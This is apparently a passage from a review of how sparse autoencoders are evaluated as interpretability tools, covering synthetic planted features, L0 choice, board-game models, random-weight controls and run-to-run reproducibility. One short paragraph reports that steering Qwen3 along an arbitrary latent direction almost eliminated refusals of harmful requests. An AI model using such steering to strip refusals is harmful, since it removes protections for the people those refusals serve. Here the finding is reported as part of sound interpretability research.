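Researchers can read a toy network's feature directions from its weights, but an SAE has to find them from activations alone. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations, without a network. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them with random positive strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, all with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so that both settings matched the data.

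The four designs were TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can differ between samples. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct its input using only the first part of its dictionary, which encourages general features to appear there.

| Planted firing rates | TopK | BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
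|---|---|---|
| Every feature active on 0.625 per cent of samples | 99.9 per cent of features recovered | almost none recovered |
| Rates from about 6 per cent down to 1 in 300,000 | 43 per cent recovered | 7 to 9 per cent recovered |

The failures were not visible in the reconstructions. When features fired at equal rates, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance, although only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When the rates were unequal, all four designs explained about 71 per cent. A large dictionary in a small space can approximate most vectors without containing the right directions. This fits the same group's finding that SAEs with partly random directions reconstruct real activations fairly well.

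The test is hard because 100 dimensions may be barely enough even for an ideal decoder that knows the directions. For 20 active features out of 3,200, the compressed-sensing quantity k log(m/k) is about 101. But TopK found nearly all the features when the rates were equal, so the data contained enough information, and the other designs must have failed because of how they were built or trained. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions.

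SAEs find frequent features first because training minimises the average error over all samples, and learning a feature's direction lowers the error only on samples where that feature is active. In the unequal test, the most common feature is active about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. The most frequent 8 per cent of the planted features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activations, and the most frequent 43 per cent account for about 99 per cent. An SAE can therefore miss most of the planted features and lose little reconstruction accuracy. If language models have a similar long tail of rare features, good reconstruction is very weak evidence that a dictionary is complete.

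### The wrong L0 mixes features

Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs the correct L0, which nobody knows for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied the effect of setting L0 incorrectly. They planted 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between the features' activations and an average of 11 active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature exactly. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct but others mixed features together, and with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

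A small calculation shows why. Suppose two perpendicular features each have strength 1, the second is active on half of the samples that contain the first, and the SAE can use only one latent on these samples. A latent pointing exactly along the first feature gives a squared error of 0 when that feature is alone and 1 when both are active, or 0.5 on average. Tilting the latent 20 degrees towards the second feature changes these errors to 0.12 and 0.36, which reduces the average by about half, to 0.24.

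In the 50-feature test, the trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct dictionary and the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. In a smaller test with five features, they started an SAE at the correct answer and lowered L0 only from 2 to 1.8. The latents mixed in positive components of features that tended to occur with their own, and negative components of features that tended not to.

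This undermines a common way of comparing SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. At a low L0, the plot would favour a wrong dictionary over the right one. The same problem can occur when L0 is too high. Bal trained TopK SAEs on a toy network that stored 22 features in 8 dimensions. SAEs with 4 active latents recovered all the features, while those with 13 recovered only 11 per cent of them, despite a reconstruction error about 34 times lower.

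Bal also found that a latent can match a feature's direction but never be active when the feature is present. This happened for 2 of the 22 features in a well-trained SAE and 17 in a poorly trained one. Pairs of features with opposite directions cause some of these cases. The usual measure ignores sign, so a latent for one feature also counts as a match for its opposite, but it can be active for only one of them.

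To estimate the right L0 without knowing the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average overlap between latents' directions, since latents that mix features share components. In the artificial data, this overlap was smallest at the true L0. In SAEs trained on the small language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and the latents were best at detecting labelled concepts near that same value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so by this measure their latents may be mixtures. The evidence for an exact value is weaker, because for Gemma the overlap stays nearly flat over a wide range of L0.

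These tests also contain dense features. In the 50-feature data, firing rates fall steadily from 34.5 to 5 per cent, so about 40 features are active on more than 10 per cent of samples. The SAE still recovered them all at the correct L0. So high firing rates alone don't prevent recovery, at least when every feature has a dimension to itself and is completely off on some samples.

### A benchmark with hierarchy and correlation

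Real features probably combine all these difficulties. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. Of these, 10,880 belong to trees in which a feature can be active only if its more general parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent are never active together, and weaker correlations run across the whole set. Firing rates range from 0.05 to 40 per cent. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in Gemma-2-2b would be equally crowded.

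They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than features too. To score an SAE, they paired each latent with the planted feature closest to it in direction and measured how well the latent detected that feature. The score, F1, combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

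The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the SAEs did not fully extract information that was linearly available. Matryoshka SAEs did best here despite poor reconstruction, but they had recovered almost nothing in Korznikov and colleagues' test with equal rates. The ranking of designs depends on what researchers plant, so a good score on one artificial dataset is weak evidence about another.

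Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next. They gave the best reconstructions, but their latents were poor detectors. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that features overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched fewer of the true features. A more powerful encoder can apparently use accidental overlaps to improve its reconstruction. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same planted features to check whether the scores that researchers compute for SAEs on real models reflect true quality.

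Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs, not the hypothesis that features are linear. The claim about SAEs is well supported for their data, but the claim about linearity goes too far if it is meant to apply to language models. The benchmark shows that SAEs can fail even when a sparse list of features exists, so SAE failures on language models are neither strong evidence against such a list nor evidence for one.

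### Board games

Transformers trained on games offer a compromise between artificial data and language. Researchers know which facts about the board a good player needs, although they don't plant features in the models. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two eight-layer models with 512 dimensions, one trained only on lists of moves from chess games and the other only on lists of moves from Othello games. Earlier work had shown that linear probes could read the state of the board from the models' activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth layer.

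They tested for simple properties such as "there is a white knight on f3", of which chess has 768 (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares). They used two scores:

- Coverage takes the single latent that best detects each property and averages the F1 scores.
- Board reconstruction first finds latents that indicate a property correctly at least 95 per cent of the time, then uses all of them together to predict the boards in new games.

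The table gives the best results for each method. The random network has the same architecture as the trained model but untrained weights.

| Game and score | SAE on a random network | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

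The low scores on the random network show that the SAEs detect something the models learned. The gap between coverage and reconstruction is more informative about a feature basis. A latent that is active only for a common arrangement of several pieces reliably indicates each of those pieces, but misses most other boards where that piece is on the same square. Many such latents together can reconstruct the board even though few match a single property. The SAE may have split the model's features into narrower ones, or the model itself may represent arrangements, in which case the researchers' list of properties is the wrong standard for evaluating the SAE. Probes can't distinguish these possibilities, because a property can be easy to read from the activations without being one of the model's own units.

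Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on which properties researchers think of. They also found that latents usually describe the board relative to the player about to move ("my king is pinned") rather than by colour. They avoided this problem by using only positions where White was about to move, but in a less familiar domain researchers might not have noticed it.

Othello may also be a poor substitute for language in sparsity, the property that matters most here. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that dictionary features in an Othello model are far denser than in language models, and that more of them become active as the board fills up. In the late MLP layers, the number of active features (L0) came close to 128, the full width of the model, so the sparse code was hardly simpler than the original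 vector. The dictionary training was probably not optimal, according to the paper, but a mostly full board does give a model many facts to represent at once.

### What a planted answer assumes

Experiments with planted features can show that a method fails and why, but not whether language models have a sparse feature basis, because the experimenter built one into the data. An SAE returns a dictionary whatever it is trained on, even isotropic Gaussian data, which has no special directions.

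Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark reproduces several results seen in language models, such as the gap between SAEs and probes and the good performance of Matryoshka SAEs despite their poor reconstructions. A sparse basis could therefore explain these results. To conclude that it is the best explanation, we would need to know that data with a different structure do not produce the same pattern.

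Synthetic datasets now include dense, correlated and hierarchical features. But in both of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's datasets, every feature is still a single direction that switches on and off. Correlations between features affect which ones are active together, but do not add a subspace in which activations vary smoothly on every token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list features that lie on curved surfaces as a future extension, though they expect SAEs to be hard to score on such data. They also propose building artificial datasets under several rival hypotheses and comparing SAE training on each with SAE training on language-model activations. This would test the sparse-basis hypothesis, whereas existing experiments mostly test the SAE.

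## What trained dictionaries find, and how they compare with random controls

Without planted features to check a dictionary against, researchers check whether the text that activates each latent forms a sensible pattern, and whether changing the latent changes the model's output as expected. Early results were encouraging, but partly random dictionaries get similar scores on several of these tests, and so do dictionaries for untrained language models.

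### From a one-layer transformer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Both 2023 studies found latents with clear meanings in small models. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer, one latent was active on Arabic script and another on DNA sequences. Each of these latents corresponds to a definite set of tokens, so the group could check its meaning by calculating how much more likely those tokens were when the latent was active.

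Most latents have no such simple definition, and there are too many for people to read, so Cunningham and colleagues used automated interpretability. A language model generates a short description of each latent from passages that activate it. A model then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages, and the score measures how accurate the predictions are. Testing only on the passages with the strongest activations could inflate the score, so Cunningham and colleagues repeated the scoring on randomly chosen passages. They concluded that the choice of passages did not explain the high scores.

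In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a large model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. About 2 per cent of latents in the smallest SAE and 65 per cent in the largest were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest SAE therefore had about 12 million live latents.

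Some latents responded to one concept in many forms. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and several other languages, and also on pictures of the bridge, although the group had trained the SAE only on text. Another latent responded to errors in code, including a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, division by zero and invalid arguments. It did not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not just detecting an odd token.

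Templeton and colleagues measured specificity, meaning whether the concept is present when the latent is active, for four latents they had chosen because they were easy to interpret. They asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well each latent's description fitted the text for about 1,000 of its activations, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations almost always fitted the description, while weak ones often occurred on related material, such as other San Francisco landmarks. They found sensitivity, meaning whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present, harder to measure.

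They also steered the model by fixing a latent at an unusually high or low value as the model ran. With the bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising the code-error latent made the model invent an error message for correct code, and lowering it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. These directions clearly influence the output, but steering with values several times above the normal maximum doesn't show how much the model relies on the same latents in ordinary text.

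Steering experiments also need a comparison with other directions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides one for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. On a set of harmful requests, the 4-billion-parameter model refused 69 per cent of the time without steering, 95 per cent with the direction of a refusal latent added, and only 2 per cent with that of a random latent. The choice of latent matters, but strong steering along an arbitrary direction is not a neutral baseline, since it almost eliminated refusals. The test also identifies refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it could count disrupted text as a failure to refuse.

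### Comparisons with neurons and principal components

Templeton and colleagues tested whether SAE latents merely copy the model's neurons, which would make SAEs unnecessary. In a random sample of latents from the smallest Claude dictionary, 82 per cent had a correlation of 0.3 or less with even the most similar neuron in any earlier layer. In a separate comparison, 100 random latents scored significantly higher on automated interpretability than 100 random neurons. This result is better evidence for the dictionary as a whole than the bridge and code-error examples, because nobody selected the latents for being interpretable.

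*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) makes broader comparisons, using more than 200 SAEs on two open models. One of its tests, sparse probing, starts with a labelled concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. The researchers find the latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then train a simple classifier on one or a few of them. If a single latent is enough to identify the texts with the concept, the dictionary has isolated something close to it.

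Shi and colleagues found that SAEs scored higher than neurons, principal components and raw entries of the residual stream on both sparse probing and automated interpretability. In Gemma-2-2B, the raw entries reached a probing accuracy of 0.65, and all the SAEs were significantly better. This favours sparse dictionaries over PCA and the model's own coordinates for finding single concepts. However, principal components are built to capture variance, so their poor interpretability doesn't show that the subspace they span is unimportant.

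SAE training forces most latents to be off, so a small number of active latents is not direct evidence of sparsity in the model. To test for sparsity, we need to compare activations with data that lack sparse structure. Deng, Tao and Benton did this in a 2023 study and found that sparse combinations of directions described language-model activations significantly better than they described control datasets. Activations seemed sparsest in the first and last layers.

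Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made a similar comparison for word vectors. SAEs produced somewhat sparser codes for word vectors than for Gaussian data with the same mean and variance. But passing either kind of data through a small random network made it look sparser. Some of the sparse structure in activations may therefore come from the input and the network's architecture rather than from what the network has learned.

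### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic tests showed that good reconstructions can hide wrong features, also asked how much a dictionary has to learn to do well on standard tests. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with three controls that used the same data and settings:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder and offsets, so a latent can learn when to be active but not what direction it contributes to the reconstruction.
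- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. After each training step, the program moves any direction that has gone too far back to this limit.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions are random and never change. Training adjusts the activation threshold and the decoder, so chance largely determines which text activates a latent.

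The controls scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. On sparse probing with one latent, the controls scored 0.69 and the SAEs 0.72. On causal editing, the controls scored 0.73 and the SAEs 0.72.

The causal editing test, RAVEL, measures whether an edit can change one fact about a subject without changing others. For example, the researchers encode "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and train a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others.

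The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds. The frozen decoder and frozen encoder each had the initialisation that Korznikov and colleagues judged best for it.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
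| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder has the best probing score of the controls, close to that of the trained SAE, but is much worse at editing. The soft-frozen decoder is the best control at editing, where it matches the trained SAE, but it is worse at probing. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama-3-8B. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of the 60 comparisons on single-latent probing and causal editing, and in all 30 on explained variance. Saying that random controls "match" trained SAEs is therefore an overstatement, although the differences are small enough to be worrying.

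Some of the differences are too small to interpret. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* estimates how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable. For an SAE on the same layer of Gemma, the threshold is 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.035 for probing with one latent. A gap of 0.03 is therefore probably real for interpretability but could be noise for probing. The control's lead of 0.01 in causal editing means little, because the standard deviation across seeds was about 0.04 to 0.05.

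We also learn little from causal editing at the other two sites, where all the scores are near 0.5, as Shi and colleagues point out. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, because it fails to change the target fact but perfectly preserves the others. In Llama, one frozen-decoder control explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

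### What the controls can still learn

Shi and colleagues object that the controls are only partly random, because training still adjusts everything that isn't frozen. This matters most for the frozen decoder. Automated interpretability and sparse probing depend on when and how strongly a latent activates, not on its decoder direction. An encoder trained with a random decoder could still learn to detect the model's features. A good score for this control therefore shows that the tests are a poor check on decoder directions, but the latents may still detect something real.

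The frozen encoder is a better control for these two tests, and it scores lower. Only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability, where guessing would give 0.5. Its probing accuracy of 0.64 is close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from raw entries of the residual stream. An SAE therefore keeps most of its advantage over raw entries when its decoder is random, but loses most of it when its encoder is random.

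The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. Each direction can be written as

0.8 × (the random starting direction) + 0.6 × (a perpendicular direction that training chooses),

because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular feature. A soft-frozen latent can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a feature. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 completely random directions would typically reach only about 0.09.

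Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that an arbitrary feature lies within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The dictionary therefore almost certainly can't contain the feature's exact direction, but it can contain directions substantially aligned with it. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which reduces the learned part from 0.6 to about 0.31, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. These losses are small for such a tight constraint, so the objection weakens their conclusion but doesn't overturn it.

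The frozen decoder is only partly random, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as real activations. The directions therefore favour the dimensions in which activations vary most. With directions drawn evenly from all dimensions, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43, but the score for probing with one latent fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. Some of the control's success at reconstruction therefore comes from the activations' covariance, which PCA also uses.

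Training matters more when the probe can use several latents. With one latent, the best control makes about 10 per cent more errors than the trained SAE, but with five it makes about a third more. Across the three sites, the control's accuracy with five latents is between 3.0 and 7.9 per cent lower than the SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues consider these gaps small and see them as evidence that even groups of trained latents have little advantage. But a concept may well correspond to several latents if the dictionary has split it, so the test with five latents may be fairer.

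Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not a judgment of SAEs themselves. They recommend that researchers who propose a new SAE train all three controls alongside it and report the gap on each test. A large gap would show that the learned parts matter for that test. A small gap could mean either that the SAE has failed or that the test is too easy.

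### Dictionaries for untrained transformers

Another control is to train SAEs as usual, but on a language model with randomized weights. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomized versions of each. One version used the model's initial weights, from before training. In another, they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In a third, they did the same but kept the trained matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

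The random and trained transformers often had similar reconstruction and interpretability scores. The gap in interpretability was larger for small models than for large ones. This is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that interpretability scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

Heap and colleagues ran another control to test whether the scores would be high for any input. In a trained transformer, they replaced each token's vector with new random noise every time the token occurred, and interpretability was near chance. A random transformer receives the same vector each time a given token appears, and that regularity may be enough for an SAE to find latents that a judge can describe.

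The latents support this explanation. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random transformers, many latents responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represented more abstract properties. The SAE for the largest model had 262,144 latents, about five times the number of tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, which is enough for one latent per token with most of the dictionary left over.

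Token identity is a real property of a random transformer's activations, so an SAE that finds it isn't necessarily wrong. But the transformer didn't learn it, and a high score for a latent that detects the word "bridge" is no evidence that the model has a feature for bridges. The code-error latent in Claude is much harder to dismiss as a token detector, because it responds to different tokens in different programming languages and doesn't respond to the same misspelling in English.

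The board-game tests don't have this problem. Random models scored far below trained ones, probably because you can't tell where the pieces are from a single move. Heap and colleagues suggest that games differ from language because useful concepts in chess need not be rare, while many concepts in language are rare and closely tied to particular words. Tests of language models would better distinguish trained models from random ones if they used properties that can't be identified from a single token.

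### Counting the latents in an edit

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) designed a test around a task researchers already understood fairly well. GPT-2 small reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, and it has to name the recipient, "Mary". The relevant properties are the recipient's name, the repeated name, and the order in which the two names first appear.

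Their sparse-control test works as follows:

1. Take two prompts that differ in only one of these properties, such as the recipient's name.
2. Record the activation vectors for both prompts at places in the model that matter for the task.
3. In the first vector, remove the contributions of a few active latents and add those of a few latents that are active on the second prompt.
4. Compare the effect on the output with the effect of replacing the whole vector.

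The researchers can choose different latents for each prompt and don't need to describe them. A dictionary can therefore succeed even if its units don't correspond to human concepts, but only if a few latents carry most of the property. Makelov and colleagues point out that editing would be trivial without a limit on the number of latents, because changing enough random directions can produce almost any vector.

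Trained SAEs did worse than dictionaries the researchers built from labels for the three properties. But Shi and colleagues report that an SAE with its decoder frozen at random directions did much worse than the trained SAEs. This is the clearest sign in these comparisons that training gives decoder directions useful structure that random directions lack.

The difference from RAVEL probably comes from the limit on the number of latents. RAVEL's mask can copy many latents at once, and the score does not depend on how many it uses. If an edit requires a change along one direction, a latent that points along that direction can make the whole change alone. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.09 to the direction can account for less than 1 per cent of the squared length of the change, so a random dictionary needs many latents.

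However, this result comes from one task in one small model, and the trained SAEs had two problems. When two properties were present at slightly different strengths, SAEs trained on the task tended to learn only the stronger one. They also split properties with two possible values into many latents that had no clear interpretation. Makelov and colleagues reproduced both problems in toy models. The trained dictionaries were better than random ones, but they were not complete and did not consist of the simplest units for the task.

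### What an interpretability score can support

A high automated interpretability score means that a description predicts when a latent is active in the test passages. For a typical latent, Korznikov and colleagues used 50 passages that activate it and 50 random passages that don't. This test measures specificity much better than sensitivity. A latent that responds to half of all mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge could score as highly as one that responds to all of them, because random passages rarely mention the bridge.

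Feature absorption causes such gaps in practice. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that is active on 95 per cent of them but misses an arbitrary 5 per cent, because more specific latents represent those words instead. When they increased dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, automated interpretability scores generally improved, but absorption worsened for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. A larger dictionary can therefore score higher on interpretability even if its latents represent the concepts less completely.

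No one has established how well these scores track the recovery of true features. Researchers can test some other SAE scores on synthetic data with planted features, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* explains that automated interpretability needs natural-language text, which those data lack. Large releases also don't always include these scores. He et al. evaluated their dictionaries mainly by reconstruction and by how well the model worked with the reconstructed activations, and left broader tests of interpretability to future work.

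Interpretability scores thus support the fairly modest claim that many latents detect something people can describe, and do so better than neurons. We also need a comparison with a random transformer to attribute this pattern to the model's training, and a test that depends on the decoder directions to say anything about them. A dictionary that passed all these tests could still be one of several equally good ones, since each score evaluates a single dictionary and none requires a second training run to find the same latents.

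## Whether retraining gives the same features

If a model has one true set of features and SAEs can find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should contain the same latents, apart from their order. A larger dictionary should contain them too, along with features that the smaller one had no room for. In practice, many latents reappear in almost every run, but some hardly ever do, and larger dictionaries replace some latents as well as adding new ones.

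### Matching latents between runs

Latent 411 in one run usually has nothing to do with latent 411 in another, because the order of the latents depends on the random starting weights. Researchers therefore pair latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and usually count two latents as the same if the similarity is at least 0.7. They form the pairs in one of two ways:

- One-to-one matching gives each latent its own partner and chooses the pairing with the highest average similarity. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds this pairing.
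- Many-to-one matching takes the most similar latent in the other dictionary, so several latents can share a partner.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the two rules match nearly the same set of latents.

A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, because in 768 dimensions the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction would typically reach only about 0.14. But the threshold allows angles of up to 46 degrees, so two pairs of perpendicular axes in the same plane would match even if one pair were rotated 45 degrees from the other. A match therefore shows that two latents point in roughly the same direction, but not that both runs found the same axes.

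### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other SAE. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

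Some of the latents without a partner were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, although the latent it was matched with in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other runs. That share fell slowly with more seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of activations rather than a universal list of the model's features.

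Gerasimov and colleagues used many more runs to measure how reliably each latent reappears. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 after layer 7, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match. The average was about 75 per cent, but few latents were close to it. About half were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

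Gerasimov and colleagues then removed random sets of either stable or unstable latents from the reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable latents because these are active less often (on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones). Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and only slightly worsened the model's next-token predictions, while removing the stable latents harmed both much more. Most of what the SAE contributes to reconstruction and prediction is therefore reproducible. However, both measures are averages over all tokens, so a latent could matter a lot in a few rare contexts and still barely affect them.

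Stable and unstable latents also differ in what they respond to. Typical unstable latents respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while stable ones respond to phrases such as "so as to" or to groups of related words. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88 per cent accuracy.

Reproducibility also separates trained models from random ones, which automated interpretability scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the latents' descriptions could still score well, but most of the stable latents disappeared. One possible reason is that latents for a random model mainly detect single tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so 16,384 such latents can't cover them all, and each run may produce latents for a different subset.

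### Why the rates differ

The average reappearance rate is the share of one run's latents we would expect to find in another. The 75 per cent for GPT-2 and the 42 per cent for Pythia therefore measure almost the same thing. Paulo and Belrose's test was stricter because it also required the encoder directions to match. They also used a different model, a different part of the layer and twice as many latents. No experiment explains the whole gap, but several show how much such choices affect the result.

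The rule that keeps latents sparse has a large effect on whether retraining gives the same features. The table shows some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2, all from dictionaries with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
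| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

ReLU SAEs are the most reproducible but reconstruct activations least well. Among TopK SAEs, allowing more active latents improves reconstruction but makes the dictionary less stable. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more reproducible than TopK SAEs, but Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite on Pythia-160M. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, discuss the possibility that these results differ because the studies had different numbers of dead latents. A dead latent may stay close to its random starting direction, in which case it would match a latent from another run only by chance.

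Larger dictionaries often agree less from one training run to the next. Shi and colleagues report that 94 per cent of latents matched between two GPT-2 runs with only 3,072 latents each. But the trend isn't universal. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents rose from 6 to 47 per cent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22 to 9 per cent at layer 4 of GPT-2.

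How many features match also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its latents matched under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent matched. More data doesn't seem to remove the instability entirely, since the share of unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

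The data requirement probably helps explain why rare latents are less reproducible. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, paired latents that were active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent latents.

Optimistic and pessimistic papers disagree partly because they report their results differently. Song and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.80 between paired latents, rather than the share of latents above a threshold. About 83 per cent of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so a threshold slightly lower than the usual one would give a high rate of agreement. They also chose the training settings that gave the most consistent dictionaries, so their figure shows what is achievable rather than typical.

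Agreement between runs can be low even when the data has true features. Song and colleagues planted 80 features in artificial data and trained SAEs with 160 latents on it. The SAEs' directions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the planted ones, but only 0.77 to those from other runs. An SAE with spare latents can fill them in many ways, so the results differ from run to run.

### Unstable directions in a reproducible subspace

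When a latent does not reappear after retraining, the new SAE may not capture that part of the activations, or it may represent the same part with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues' geometric results suggest that the second is often the case.

They measured the effective rank of the unstable decoder directions, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which the directions spread. The calculation uses the singular values of the matrix of directions, which measure how far the set extends along each of its main axes. If pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of them all, then

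effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

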